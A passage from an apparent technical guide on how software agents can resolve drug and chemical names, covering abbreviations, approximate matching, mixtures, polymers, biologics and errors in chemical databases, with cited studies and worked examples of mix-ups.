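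"Hydralyzine" differs from hydroxyzine by two letters, so a search based on spelling alone ranks the wrong drug higher. The current documentation doesn't specify how much two words can differ and still match, so these are names the search can probably match, not recorded results. The 2015 version, which the National Library of Medicine has since replaced, changed "abuticep" to "abatacept", a difference of three single-letter edits.

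*An Approximate Matching Method for Clinical Drug Names* (Peters, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues, 2011) tested the original version on names that the exact and normalized searches had failed to find. In one set of 2,679 names from an emergency room's electronic prescriptions, the search ranked the right concept first for 1,525 (57%). Many of the names it missed didn't include a strength, so no single product could match.

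Spelling correction worked far less well than the search as a whole. Across the three test sets, it helped find the right concept in 42 of the 480 times the program used it. In the largest set, the program used it mostly on brand names that weren't in RxNorm, and often replaced them with other brands. Another feature, which completes shortened names, turned "PFIZ", apparently short for the manufacturer Pfizer, into Pfizerpen, a brand of penicillin.

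The library replaced the search engine in January 2022, so these rates may no longer apply. But the library still describes approximate results as "candidates for manual review", and Peters and colleagues designed the method to help human experts.

Other software may skip the review. *find_approx_rxcui* (2025), a function for the programming language R, by default returns the first result that scores at least 10. Since the 2022 change, however, a score is meaningful only relative to other results of the same search. In an example from the National Library of Medicine's *getApproximateMatch*, a search for "zocor 10 mg" returns two different RxCUIs tied for first place with a score of 12.8, and a program that takes the first result misses the tie. The first RxCUI specifies no dose form, and the second is returned without a name because the library withholds some names from users without a licence.

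Chemical names are at least as risky. In *Discriminative application of string similarity methods to chemical and non-chemical names*, Yamaguchi, Yamamoto and colleagues found them hard to group by similar spelling. Methanol and ethanol differ by one letter, as do sodium nitrate and sodium nitrite.

Exact matching can also fail when a typing error produces another real name. Iodine and Lodine, a painkiller, differ by one letter, and the FDA has received reports of mix-ups between them. An exact search accepts either name, so the agent has to rely on the purpose of the order, which is why ISMP recommends that ordering systems include a field for it.

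### A rule for accepting, ranking and holding

An agent can handle all of these cases with one procedure:

1. Search for the mention exactly as written and collect every meaning. For an abbreviation, include the meanings in ISMP's list and in the organisation's own list. If the document defines the abbreviation, use that definition.
2. If only one substance matches, accept it.
3. If several match, remove any that contradict a fact in the request. Use the rest of the context only to rank those that remain.
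4. If the remaining candidates differ in a way that matters to the action, hold.
5. If nothing matches exactly, run an approximate search for suggestions and hold. Never act on a suggestion until the user has confirmed it.

The third step depends on whether a detail rules a drug out or only makes it less likely. Suppose a doctor requests "AZT 300 mg tablets". Of the four drugs in ISMP's entry, only zidovudine comes as a 300 mg tablet in the US, so a program can rule out the other three by checking the product list. If a doctor at an HIV clinic requests only "AZT", zidovudine is the most likely meaning. Patients there also take azithromycin for infections, though, so the program can rank zidovudine first but can't rule out azithromycin.

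Removing candidates works only if the list of meanings is complete. DMF can also mean 2,5-dimethylfuran, a liquid that researchers study as a fuel. An agent that knows only the solvent and the multiple sclerosis drug might see "5 mL of DMF", rule out the drug because it is a solid, and conclude that DMF must mean the solvent.

Whether a difference matters depends on what the agent is about to do. For a purchase or a prescription, a different substance nearly always matters. For a literature search, the agent can search for both meanings of DMF and label the results. For a drug-interaction check, it can test every candidate and ask only if the results differ. The agent doesn't need to pause when two database records draw the same substance differently, as long as it confirms that they describe the same product.

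### Letting the model choose from context

Readers can usually work out shorthand from context. In a neurologist's note, "DMF for MS" means dimethyl fumarate for multiple sclerosis. Each abbreviation helps to explain the other, and the solvent dimethylformamide and the drug morphine sulfate wouldn't make sense there. A capable language model can also use this context, but a fixed table can't. RxNorm's table would turn "CP" into the antihistamine chlorpheniramine even in a note about chest pain.

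The system that Ahn and colleagues tested reads "CP" as "chest pain" when the context suggests it, and its mappings were completely wrong less often than the hospital's earlier human ones. A designer could reasonably argue that an agent that asks about every abbreviation slows people down without being safer than the humans it replaces.

But the model expands the abbreviation before it searches. If it expands "CP" to "chest pain", the search returns only concepts related to chest pain. If the writer meant chlorpheniramine, the drug won't be among the results, and neither the agent nor the user can see that "CP" had another possible meaning. The agent should search for the unexpanded "CP" and then have the model rank the results.

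Context can also favour several candidates at once, because drugs with similar names or abbreviations sometimes treat the same patients. The people who made the errors on ISMP's list presumably had context too, since nurses and pharmacists normally see an abbreviation as part of an order. When the meaning is uncertain, ISMP advises asking the person who wrote the abbreviation.

A correct rule about a patient can still lead to the wrong decision if the drug name is misread. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, describes a pharmacist who mistook Brintellix, an antidepressant, for the blood thinner Brilinta and refused to fill the prescription because the patient couldn't safely take blood thinners.

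Even so, 8.5% of the system's mappings were completely wrong. That rate, about one in twelve, may be acceptable for research data, where someone can correct a mapping later, but it would be far too high for prescriptions. The test covered full terms as well as abbreviations, so the rate for abbreviations alone could be higher or lower. It is better for the model to suggest extra meanings, rank the candidates and explain its ranking, while the rule determines whether the agent can proceed. When a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, as in a literature search, the model can make the choice.

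An organisation can reduce the number of holds by defining common abbreviations in advance. If a chemistry group records that TEA always means triethylamine in its protocols, the agent gets a single exact match for TEA in those protocols. The entry should apply only to that group, because a cosmetics laboratory may use TEA to mean triethanolamine.

### Three requests, three outcomes

Suppose a doctor asks for "tacrolimus 0.1% ointment, twice a day" for a patient's eczema. "Tacrolimus" matches one ingredient exactly, and the strength and form narrow the match to one clinical drug. The agent accepts the match and shows it to the doctor for confirmation as usual.

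In the second request, a chemist asks the agent to buy the TEA for a protocol that lists "TEA (1.01 g, 10 mmol)". Neither the protocol nor the laboratory's list defines the abbreviation. The candidate set contains triethylamine, triethanolamine and salts of tetraethylammonium. Dividing 1.01 g by 0.010 mol gives 101 g/mol, which a program compares with each candidate:

| Candidate | Molar mass | Fits 101 g/mol? |
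|---|---|---|
| Triethylamine | 101.19 g/mol | Yes |
| Triethanolamine | 149.19 g/mol | No |
| Tetraethylammonium chloride | 165.70 g/mol | No |

Other tetraethylammonium salts don't fit either, because the ion alone weighs 130 g/mol. Only triethylamine remains, so the agent can use its CAS number, 121-44-8.

If the protocol gave a volume instead of a mass, the evidence would be much weaker. Ten millimoles is about 1.40 mL of triethylamine or 1.33 mL of triethanolamine, because triethanolamine has a higher molar mass but is also denser. A rough figure like "about 1.4 mL" wouldn't reliably distinguish them. The agent could still rank triethylamine first if the reaction needed a simple base, but it would have to ask before buying.

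In the third request, the doctor writes "TAC 0.1% ointment, twice a day" for the patient with eczema. "TAC" could mean triamcinolone or tacrolimus. Both come as a 0.1% ointment, doctors prescribe both for eczema, and patients can use either twice a day, so the agent can't tell from the request which one the doctor means.

If the patient's record says the eczema is on the eyelids, tacrolimus is more likely, because triamcinolone, unlike tacrolimus, is a steroid and can thin delicate skin. But the doctor may have overlooked the location, or may want a few days of the steroid. Because the two drugs have different risks, the agent holds the prescription and lists tacrolimus first among the possible meanings.

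## Substances that have no usable identifier

"TAC" can mean more than one drug, but each of those drugs has its own code. Many substances have no code precise enough to order from. Some, such as lavender oil, contain dozens of compounds in varying amounts. Others, such as a reagent dissolved in a solvent, are usually listed under the code of just one ingredient.

Glüge, McNeill and Scheringer (2023), in *Getting the SMILES right*, counted 23,184 substances in the database for REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, as of April 2022. Only 8,590 (37%) met their conditions, which included being organic and having one main constituent. Some of the rest do have a structure, since the team also excluded inorganic compounds and about 5,400 substances with the wrong type of registration. Even among those that met the conditions, 44 had no public CAS number, SMILES or InChI, so an agent would have only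 a name, such as "SUNA" or "CS 372".

A University of York page summarises a wider survey, published in 2020, of 22 chemical inventories from the EU and 18 other countries:

| Type of entry | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Single compounds with a CAS number | 157,000 |
| Polymers | 37,000 |
| Substances described by how manufacturers produce them | 17,000 |
| Substances from fossil or biological sources | 15,000 |
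| Simple mixtures | 5,000 |
| No CAS number, but another identifier | 70,000 |
| Identity kept confidential | 50,000 |

The polymers, mixtures, complex substances and confidential entries make up about 35% of the total. Chemistry World's *Number of industrial chemicals being produced globally grossly underestimated* likewise reports that more than a third of the substances can't be explicitly identified. The survey left out medicines and pesticides.

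These figures count each substance once, so they don't show how often an agent will encounter it. Simple mixtures are the smallest group in the table, but they include solutions, which laboratories often order.

### How a resolver returns a simpler molecule

Suppose a clinic's agent looks up "polyethylene glycol 3350", a common laxative made of long-chain molecules. If the resolver finds no single structure for the full name, it may drop "poly" and "3350" and return ethylene glycol, the poisonous liquid in antifreeze. The result has a valid structure and a CAS number that passes the check-digit test, so the agent receives no error.

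A resolver can make this kind of mistake by deleting words it treats as clutter, as ToolUniverse's drug search does, or by recognising only one ingredient of a mixture. If it uses a language model as a last resort, the model may also cause the mistake by suggesting a familiar molecule because the prompt requires a structure.

*The Next Frontier of Environmental Unknowns* (Lai, Clark and colleagues, 2022) explains that a database record for a complex substance may show one representative molecule or only part of a structure. Software that imports such a record can also lose the symbols for a variable side group or a repeating unit, leaving what looks like an ordinary molecule.

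| Request | Simpler molecule | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene glycol 3350 | Ethylene glycol | The chain, and with it the right substance |
| Boron tribromide, 1 M in dichloromethane | Boron tribromide | Solvent and concentration |
| Rape oil, reaction products with diethylenetriamine | Diethylenetriamine | The oil and the reaction |
| Liposomal amphotericin B | Amphotericin B | The formulation that determines the dose |

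It is best to identify these substances before looking them up. ElectroChemLLM, the system that Mohanty and colleagues built for battery fluids, first picks out known materials that no single small molecule can represent. An agent can similarly check the request for words such as "poly", "solution", "extract", "reaction products" and "liposomal". If one of these words is in the request but missing from the resolved record, the agent shouldn't accept the match.

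A word list will raise some false alarms, such as flagging the antibiotic polymyxin as a polymer. A false alarm only requires the agent to do a second lookup or ask a question.

### Mixtures and solutions

The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance for identification and naming of substances under REACH and CLP* (2023) explains that, under EU law, a substance doesn't include any solvent that can be separated without changing the substance. Suppliers often follow the same logic and label a solution with the CAS number of the dissolved compound, which leaves the solvent and concentration unspecified.

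The solvent can affect safety. Tert-butyllithium, a reagent that catches fire in air, is commonly sold dissolved in pentane or heptane. Clark, McEwen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Capturing mixture composition* that these solvents differ greatly in how easily they evaporate, which matters for a liquid that can ignite when spilled.

Clark, McEwen and colleagues designed a file format called Mixfile to record such details. It stores three essential things about a mixture:

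- the compounds, by structure where possible and otherwise by name
- the quantity of each, which can be a range, a minimum or blank
- the hierarchy, which shows whether an ingredient is itself a mixture

The hierarchy is useful for a reagent such as butyllithium in hexanes. Hexanes is a blend of similar molecules, so the file lists butyllithium and hexanes as the two ingredients, then lists the blend's molecules under hexanes. If the supplier doesn't give those molecules' proportions, the file leaves them blank.

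Software can condense a Mixfile into a single line called a MInChI, or Mixtures InChI. InChI Trust's *Mixtures InChI* (2019) gives one for boron tribromide in dichloromethane, made up of these parts in order:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `0.00.1S` | Draft version of MInChI, using standard InChIs |
| `BBr3/c2-1(3)4` | First compound, boron tribromide |
| `CH2Cl2/c2-1-3/h1H2` | Second compound, dichloromethane |
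| `n{1&2}` | The two compounds sit side by side in the hierarchy |
| `g{1mr0&}` | The first is at 1 × 10^0 moles per litre; the second makes up the rest |

A program can compare two mixtures by comparing these parts. In one example from Clark and colleagues, one solution contains 90 g/L of dimethylamine and another contains 1.9 to 2.1 mol/L in a different solvent. The program calculates dimethylamine's molar mass (about 45 g/mol) from its formula, then divides 90 by 45 to get 2 mol/L, so the solutions have the same strength and differ only in the solvent.

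A MInChI omits ingredient names, and its list of compounds leaves out any ingredient without a structure, so the agent should also keep the full Mixfile or the supplier's original description. MInChI was still in development in 2022, according to Lai and colleagues, so an agent can't count on finding one in a catalogue.

An agent will usually have to build a mixture's record from text such as "2 M in THF". Clark (2019), in *Mixtures*, reports a success rate of about 95% on thousands of descriptions, mostly from online catalogues, using 250 text rules and 280 name lookups. The team wrote the rules by hand while working through such descriptions, so the success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar catalogue.

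No parser can recover details that the author left out. Mohanty and colleagues tried to convert 41,412 descriptions of battery fluids to moles per litre and could convert every reported ingredient in only 41.3% of them. When the solvent conversion failed, it was nearly always because the paper gave an incomplete solvent composition or none. Their software assumes that a solvent ratio is by volume if the paper doesn't specify, but an agent preparing a mixture should ask.

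Suppose a chemist asks the agent to buy the boron tribromide for a protocol that lists "BBr3 (1.0 M in DCM, 12 mL, 12 mmol)". The agent splits the text into a compound, a concentration and a solvent, and resolves DCM to dichloromethane. The listed volume and molar amount agree, because 12 mL of a 1.0 M solution contains 12 mmol.

A search by boron tribromide's CAS number, 10294-33-4, may return the pure liquid as well as the 1.0 M solution in dichloromethane. Pure boron tribromide has a density of about 2.64 g/mL and a molar mass of 250.5 g/mol, so 12 mL contains about 126 mmol, while 12 mL of the solution contains 12 mmol. A robot that measured out 12 mL of the pure liquid instead of the solution would add more than ten times the intended amount of a compound that reacts violently with water. The agent should order the solution by its catalogue number, after checking the solvent and concentration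 on the product page.

Some reagents also weaken in storage. Chemists remeasure the concentration of organolithium solutions before use, so a robot should use the latest measurement for that bottle rather than the catalogue value.

### Substances of variable composition

Regulators use the term UVCB for substances of unknown or variable composition, complex reaction products and biological materials. Petroleum fractions and essential oils are examples. Lai and colleagues put UVCBs at 20% to 40% of the chemicals registered in the EU and the US.

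Many UVCBs have CAS numbers, but the entries describe a source or a process instead of a molecule. CAS number 64742-91-2, for example, is "Distillates, petroleum, steam-cracked". ECHA uses names of the form "Reaction products of" followed by the starting materials. Two deliveries can fit the same description but contain different proportions of the same compounds, or even different compounds.

Lai and colleagues describe how much this can matter. Researchers who compared samples of white spirit, a petroleum solvent, from several years and places found that its properties had hardly changed. Samples of ginkgo extract, however, differed so much that safety tests on one might not apply to another. In a review of 155 UVCB registrations, an average of 49% had used a test material that didn't match the substance the company was registering.

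The agent therefore needs to record where the material came from and how the supplier produced it. For a plant extract, ECHA lists the species, the part of the plant and the extraction process as the main identifiers, along with the known composition. A chromatographic fingerprint, which shows the pattern of compounds in a sample, can help to compare deliveries. A purity figure such as "99% pure" doesn't help to identify a UVCB, because ECHA says the degree of purity "has no meaning" for these substances.

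Some manufactured substances contain several main compounds in predictable proportions. ECHA normally names a substance after one compound if that compound makes up at least 80% of its weight. A liquid with 87% o-xylene and 10% m-xylene is therefore named "o-xylene", while one with 50% m-xylene and 45% o-xylene is named "reaction mass of m-xylene and o-xylene". An agent that orders "o-xylene" without specifying a minimum purity could receive the 87% liquid when the chemist needs nearly pure o-xylene.

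### Polymers

A polymer consists of long molecules built by linking many small ones, called monomers. The chains in a sample usually vary in length, so a single structure can't represent them all. Polyethylene glycol has the formula H(OCH2CH2)*n*OH, where *n* is the number of repeating units. Each unit weighs 44.05 g/mol and the two ends together weigh 18.02 g/mol, so:

molar mass = 44.05*n* + 18.02

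Polyethylene glycol 400, a liquid, and polyethylene glycol 3350, a waxy solid, have the same CAS number, 25322-68-3. The number in each name is the approximate average molar mass, which corresponds to about 9 units per chain for the first and 76 for the second. A program that loses the repeat symbol *n* can in effect set it to 1, which turns polyethylene glycol 3350, used as a laxative, into ethylene glycol, used in antifreeze.

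A monomer can also be far more dangerous than its polymer. Polyacrylamide helps remove particles from drinking water, while its monomer, acrylamide, damages nerves and probably causes cancer. Among other errors, Glüge and colleagues looked in ECHA's database for substances registered as polymers but shown with the structure of a monomer. An agent that computed an InChIKey from such a record would get a valid key for the wrong material.

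To identify a polymer, the agent should store the repeating unit, the average molar mass and, if there is more than one kind of monomer, their ratio. These details may leave out branching or the groups at the ends of the chains, so an order should include the supplier's grade and catalogue number. For medicines, UNIIs can help because the FDA assigns different ones to polyethylene glycol 400 and 3350.

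### Biologics and special formulations

Biologics are medicines, such as antibodies, vaccines and insulin, that manufacturers usually make with living cells. An antibody has more than 10,000 atoms, too many for standard InChI software, which normally handles at most 1,024. Scientists instead describe a protein by its sequence, the order of the amino acids in its chains.

HELM (Hierarchical Editing Language for Macromolecules) is a notation for recording such sequences along with chemical changes and links between chains. The hormone oxytocin looks like this in HELM:

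`PEPTIDE1{C.Y.I.Q.N.C.P.L.G.[am]}$PEPTIDE1,PEPTIDE1,1:R3-6:R3$$$V2.0`

The letters in braces are the nine amino acids, and "[am]" marks a chemical change at the end of the chain. The next part records a bond between the first and sixth amino acids, which closes the chain into a ring. Vasopressin forms a ring in the same way, but has F instead of I at position 3 and R instead of L at position 8. Doctors use oxytocin to start labour and vasopressin to raise dangerously low blood pressure, so a resolver must compare the whole sequence rather than accept a close match.

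A sequence doesn't fully describe most large proteins. Cells attach sugar chains to many of them, and the pattern varies with the type of cell and growing conditions. The international standard ISO 11238 sets out what to record for each kind of substance, such as the sequence, internal bonds and sugar attachments for a protein, or the species and part for a plant material. The FDA follows this standard when it assigns UNIIs, but products from different manufacturers can share a UNII.

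A biosimilar is a biologic that closely resembles one already on the market. In the US, its name normally ends in four meaningless letters, as in insulin glargine-yfgn. A resolver that removes this suffix as a typing error loses the difference between manufacturers. The suffix doesn't show whether a pharmacist may switch products, because the FDA decides that separately. In 2021, the FDA designated insulin glargine-yfgn as interchangeable with Lantus, an older brand, so a pharmacist can substitute one for the other without asking the doctor if state law allows it.

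Products can also contain the same active substance and still need different doses. Amphotericin B, which treats serious fungal infections, has an ordinary InChIKey. The maximum daily dose of the conventional injection is 1.5 mg per kilogram of body weight, but doctors often give 3 to 5 mg/kg of the liposomal form, which encloses the drug in tiny spheres of fat. A 70 kg patient prescribed 5 mg/kg of the liposomal form should get 350 mg. If the agent orders 350 mg of the conventional injection instead, the patient gets more than three times the 105 mg limit, an overdose that can stop the heart.

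Suppose a doctor asks the agent for "insulin glargine, 20 units at bedtime". The name matches one active substance, with a known sequence, but the candidates include products with 100 and 300 units per millilitre. Toujeo, a brand of the more concentrated solution, acts differently in the body from Lantus, a 100-unit brand, even at the same number of units. For patients who switch from Toujeo to Lantus, the US label for Lantus gives a starting dose of 80% of the Toujeo dose, so a patient on 20 units of Toujeo would start on 16 units of Lantus.

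Insulin pens measure out units correctly, but an ordinary insulin syringe is marked for insulin at 100 units per millilitre. Someone who uses one to draw 20 units from a Toujeo pen will get 0.2 mL, which contains 60 units.

If the patient's record shows a current prescription for Toujeo, the agent can list it first. It still has to hold the order until the doctor answers, because the doctor may want to change the product. If the doctor answers "Lantus pen", the agent orders that product by name and strength and leaves any switch to insulin glargine-yfgn to the pharmacist.

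### New compounds

A chemist who designs a molecule can compute its InChIKey before anyone has made it. The key identifies the structure as drawn, but a database search for it may find nothing. The compound may be new, but it could also be known and missing from that database, or listed there as a different salt or tautomer. The chemist may also have drawn it incorrectly.

The REACH study shows why an agent shouldn't treat a failed search as proof that a compound is new. Companies make or import more than a tonne of each fully registered substance every year. But Glüge and colleagues couldn't verify a substance's identity when it had no CAS number and its InChIKey matched nothing in PubChem or the US government's CompTox database. They could check only whether the structure made chemical sense, for example whether each atom had a plausible number of bonds.

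An agent that handles a new compound should keep the chemist's drawing as the main record. It can search by the first block of the InChIKey to find stereoisomers, and try other salts and tautomers. If it still finds nothing, it should tell the chemist which databases it searched and that none of them had a match.

A systematic name gives the chemist another way to check the drawing. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) describe NISPO, a free program that writes a systematic name from a structure. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote all of its code, guided by a test in which NISPO names a molecule, OPSIN turns the name back into a structure, and a program checks whether the two structures match.

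NISPO passed this test for 98.1% of about 103 million molecules from PubChem. PubChem's own names, which come from a commercial program, passed for 99.0%. In another benchmark that Runcie and colleagues cite, GPT-5 named only 43.5% of molecules correctly. An agent can run the same test on every name NISPO produces and discard those that fail, so most of the 1.9% of failures needn't cause errors.

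The names may look odd to a chemist. For example, OPSIN accepts "Alpha-oxotryptamin" even though it lacks the usual final "e". Runcie and colleagues advise against using NISPO where names must strictly follow IUPAC's rules. They tested it only on molecules with up to 50 non-hydrogen atoms, and left out salts, metals and isotope labels. Matching structures don't prove that the chemist drew the intended molecule, so the agent should show the drawing next to the name.

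### The fallback record

When no standard code is precise enough, the agent needs a record that does the same job. Lai and colleagues suggest five levels of detail for describing each component, from most to least useful:

1. one exact structure
2. a complete list of possible structures
3. partial chemical information, such as a repeating unit or boiling range
4. an official identifier for a material defined by its source or preparation
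5. a written description

The agent should use the most detailed level it can support and keep any others it has. Here are the records for the two orders:

| Field | Mixture | Biologic |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | BBr3 (1.0 M in DCM, 12 mL, 12 mmol) | Insulin glargine, 20 units at bedtime |
| Composition or sequence | Boron tribromide, 1.0 mol/L; dichloromethane, the rest | Insulin glargine sequence; 100 units/mL |
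| Closest standard code | CAS 10294-33-4 | UNII for insulin glargine |
| What that code leaves out | Solvent and concentration | Manufacturer, strength and pen |
| Supplier or brand | The chosen supplier | Lantus |
| Product number | Catalogue number of the solution | National product code, added at the pharmacy |
| Lot number | Added on delivery | Added at the pharmacy |
| How the agent settled the identity | Solvent, strength and amounts match the protocol | The doctor chose the product |

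The composition field holds the structural drawing for a new compound, or the species, plant part and extraction process for a plant extract.

A catalogue number identifies what a supplier currently sells under that number. The supplier can change the product or stop selling it, so the agent should save a dated copy of the product page and compare it with the current page before reordering. The lot number shows which batch someone used, which matters most for extracts and reagents that weaken in storage.

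The agent must hold in any of these cases:

- The only match is one ingredient of a mixture, the monomer of a polymer, or the active substance of a medicine sold in formulations that need different doses.
- The request leaves out a detail that separates the available products, such as the solvent, concentration, average molar mass or strength.
- The usual product is unavailable and the replacement comes from a different source or process.
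- A new compound's drawing leaves its stereochemistry undefined, or NISPO's name for it doesn't convert back to the same structure.

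## When the trusted source is wrong

An agent can copy a database record perfectly and still order the wrong thing if the record is wrong. Denatonium benzoate, a bitter compound that manufacturers add to antifreeze to stop people drinking it, has the CAS number 3734-33-6. Glüge and colleagues found that the European Chemicals Agency's database showed this number beside a structure with an extra water molecule, which would make it a hydrate. A program that checked an order against that record would find that both the number and the structure matched.

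### How often a number and a structure disagree

The denatonium entry came from a check of 8,590 substances registered under REACH. Glüge and colleagues collected each substance's structures from ECHA, PubChem and CompTox, mostly by searching for its CAS number. They converted the structures to InChIs and compared them. Where the InChIs differed, they looked up the CAS number in SciFinder, a paid database that CAS runs, and treated the structure there as correct.

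| | ECHA | CompTox | PubChem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries with a structure | 8,109 | 6,564 | 6,989 |
| CAS number and structure disagree | 346 (4.3%) | 197 (3.0%) | 193 (2.8%) |
| Most common reason | Wrong structure | Wrong structure | Missing stereochemistry |
| Arrangement around a carbon double bond missing | 115 (1.4%) | 141 (2.1%) | 68 (1.0%) |
| Other stereochemistry undefined | 1,722 (21%) | 2,112 (32%) | 1,532 (22%) |

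A wrong structure may lack an atom or include a second compound that the CAS number doesn't cover. Other drawings have the right atoms and connections but lack stereochemistry. For example, ECHA's drawing of the amino acid L-tyrosine would give the same InChIKey as a mixture of both mirror-image forms.

The last two rows count separate groups. The last row isn't an error rate, because a drawing may leave stereochemistry undefined when the product is a mixture.

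When a CAS number and a structure disagree, it isn't obvious which is right. Companies supply ECHA's data, and only they know which substances they meant to register. Glüge and colleagues therefore converted the names of the 346 ECHA substances into structures as a third piece of evidence. The name matched the CAS number in 39% of cases, the listed structure in 16% and neither in 14%. The remaining 31% of names couldn't be converted. The CAS number is more likely to be right, but an agent should still hold off rather than act on it.

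Most of the ECHA structures date from January 2021, and the PubChem and CompTox data from February 2022, so the operators may have corrected some entries since. By June 2022, however, ECHA had removed only 28 of the 346 inconsistent structures and changed six.

The rates could also be too low, because the comparison can't detect an error that all three databases share. The rates don't apply to every database either. Akhondi and colleagues' *Consistency of systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases* (2012) cites a study that found structural errors in more than 70% of a sample from one database.

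A resolver can catch some errors without a second source by testing each record before accepting it. Glüge and colleagues found three kinds of such errors: carbon atoms with five bonds, salts whose charges didn't cancel, and salts whose sodium ions were drawn as sodium hydride, a compound that reacts violently with water. To find a structure that is plausible but wrong, the resolver has to compare the record with a second source.

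### How MoleculeResolver counts agreement

MoleculeResolver is a free program that automates such comparisons. Müller (2025), in *How to crack a SMILES*, describes how it finds the structure for a name or CAS number:

1. It checks that the identifier is plausible. A CAS number, for example, must pass the check-digit test.
2. It queries up to nine services, including PubChem, CompTox and CAS Common Chemistry, a free collection of records from the CAS registry. OPSIN parses the identifier if it is a name.
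3. It converts every structure it receives to a standard form and writes it as a SMILES string by fixed rules.
4. It groups identical strings and counts the services behind each one.
5. It returns the structure with the most services behind it, provided the count reaches a minimum that the user sets.

Suppose five services respond to a search for L-tyrosine. Three return the L form and two return a structure without stereochemistry. The L form is accepted if at least three services must agree, but neither structure is accepted if the minimum is four.

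The standard form can hide differences. Like the standard InChI, it drops bonds to metals, so if one service returned cisplatin and another returned transplatin, their results might appear to match.

Müller tested the program on about 6,000 names and 5,700 CAS numbers from Glüge and colleagues' corrected data. As more services had to agree, precision (the share of returned structures that were right) rose and recall (the share of expected structures that the program found) fell. Recall for names fell roughly linearly, because a typing error or an unusual spelling can make a name fail in several services. For CAS numbers, agreement stayed high across up to three databases.

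Requiring more than one service to agree on an identifier lowers recall, but an agent should usually accept this, since a missing answer leads to a hold while a wrong one can lead to ordering the wrong substance. MoleculeResolver's documentation gives a default minimum of one service, so a designer who wants a cross-check has to raise it to at least two.

Müller also recommends searching by both name and CAS number and comparing the results when they disagree. This suits an agent because a request or protocol often contains both.

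### How the program breaks ties

If the count doesn't settle the matter, MoleculeResolver applies these rules in order:

1. If the structures differ only in stereochemistry, choose the more detailed one.
2. If the search used a name, choose the structure from OPSIN.
3. Parse the names that came with each structure. If only one structure matches its own names, choose that one.
4. Choose the structure whose SMILES string comes first alphabetically.

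The first rule can substitute one drug for another. If one service correctly returns citalopram without stereochemistry and another wrongly returns escitalopram, one of citalopram's two mirror-image forms, the program picks escitalopram because its structure has more detail.

The third rule can miss errors because databases often use software to generate a systematic name from a structure. If the structure is wrong, the name will match the wrong structure, and parsing it won't reveal a conflict. The name in the user's request or the original protocol is better evidence because it doesn't come from the record being checked.

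The last rule makes the program repeatable, so the same input always gives the same output. It has nothing to do with chemistry. Suppose a neurologist asks for "DMF", and one service returns the solvent dimethylformamide while another returns the multiple sclerosis drug dimethyl fumarate. OPSIN can't parse the abbreviation, and both full names match their own structures. The SMILES strings are:

- Dimethylformamide: `CN(C)C=O`
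- Dimethyl fumarate: `COC(=O)/C=C/C(=O)OC`

Both begin with C, and N comes before O, so the program returns the solvent. It can warn that the choice wasn't unique, but the warning is off by default.

Müller built MoleculeResolver to add structures to large datasets for computer models, where an occasional wrong structure may do little harm. An agent that places orders needs different settings. The program can return every candidate instead of choosing one, and newer versions can also report which services supported each candidate and why the program selected one. The agent can use this output as its candidate set and hold the order when there is a tie.

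### Repairing a mistyped CAS number

MoleculeResolver also has a function that tries to correct CAS numbers. If a number fails the check-digit test, the function replaces digits with their neighbours on the top row of the keyboard. According to the documentation, it tries one replacement first, then two, and returns all the valid numbers that need the fewest changes.

Suppose a chemist wants isopropanol, CAS number 67-63-0, but hits the 1 just above the 0 on a numeric keypad and types 67-63-1. The weighted total is 60, so the final digit should be 0 and the number fails. The function can't restore the 0, because 0 and 1 are at opposite ends of the keyboard's top row. It tries the other digits and finds exactly one valid number with a single change:

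67-64-1, with a total of (4 × 1) + (6 × 2) + (7 × 3) + (6 × 4) = 61

That number belongs to acetone. Both are common solvents, and a laboratory that buys one probably buys the other, so the order wouldn't look unusual.

A repair can be wrong even if it is the only one the function finds. A number as short as isopropanol's has four digits before the check digit, so changing one of them by one can shift the weighted total by 1, 2, 3 or 4 in either direction. That covers eight of the nine possible mismatches with the check digit. The function will therefore find a repair for nearly any error, including errors not caused by hitting a neighbouring key, unless the digit that would have to change is at the end of the keyboard row.

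A failed check digit shows that something is wrong. Automatic repair removes that warning by substituting a valid code for the wrong substance, so the check can no longer detect the error. The agent should hold off acting and search for the name instead. *A new semi-automated workflow for chemical data retrieval and quality checking* (Gadaleta, Lombardo and colleagues, 2018) describes a more cautious program that runs the same check-digit test and warns of unexpected characters in a CAS number.

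### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Cross-checking works best when the sources' errors are independent, but chemical databases often import one another's data, including the errors. In *Three pillars for ensuring public access and integrity of chemical databases*, Williams and Richard (2025) describe a cycle in which errors spread between databases and multiply, as Williams saw when ChemSpider imported PubChem data. They add that mismatched names, numbers and structures have reached even the largest online chemical suppliers.

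Suppose two databases cover the same 10,000 substances, and each has the wrong structure for 300 of them.

If the errors are independent, the second database is also wrong about 3% of the substances the first gets wrong, or about nine of 300. In the worst case, both show the same wrong structure for all nine. Both are right about 9,409 substances, so they would agree on 9,418 and be wrong about nine of those, or 0.1%.

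Now suppose that 200 of the 300 errors in each database came from a common source, and the other 100 are independent. The databases share those 200 errors plus about one by chance. They agree on roughly 9,802 substances and are wrong about 201 of them, or 2.1%. The same method works for three databases:

| Evidence | Chance of a wrong structure if errors are independent | Chance if 200 of the 300 errors are shared |
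|---|---|---|
| One database | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Two databases agree | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Three databases agree | 0.003% | 2.1% |

Checking a second source removes nearly all the risk if its errors are independent of the first source's, but less than a third of the risk if the sources share errors. In that case, adding another source doesn't reduce the risk further.

Nobody has measured what share of their errors chemical databases have in common. But Müller acknowledges that CAS Common Chemistry, CompTox and PubChem exchange data, and still treats them as independent in the evaluation. The exchange may partly explain why agreement on CAS numbers stayed high across up to three databases. One of the four test sets also came from CAS Common Chemistry, which was among the services tested.

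PubChem can also match a name to the wrong structure, because it uses votes to decide which structure a name refers to. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *PubChem synonym filtering process using crowdsourcing* that each organisation that deposits data gets one vote per name, and at least 60% of the votes must agree, so two out of three is enough. But Clark, Williams and Ekins (2015) point out in *Machines first, humans second* that many depositors pass on data they didn't create and have no reason to correct. Three matching votes may therefore come from a single mistake.

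In data from June 2017, about 94% of PubChem's 137.6 million names appeared only once, so PubChem accepted them without a vote. Kim and colleagues note that most of these are catalogue codes or computer-generated systematic names, which people seldom type. An agent that searches for a supplier's code may still be relying on one unchecked record.

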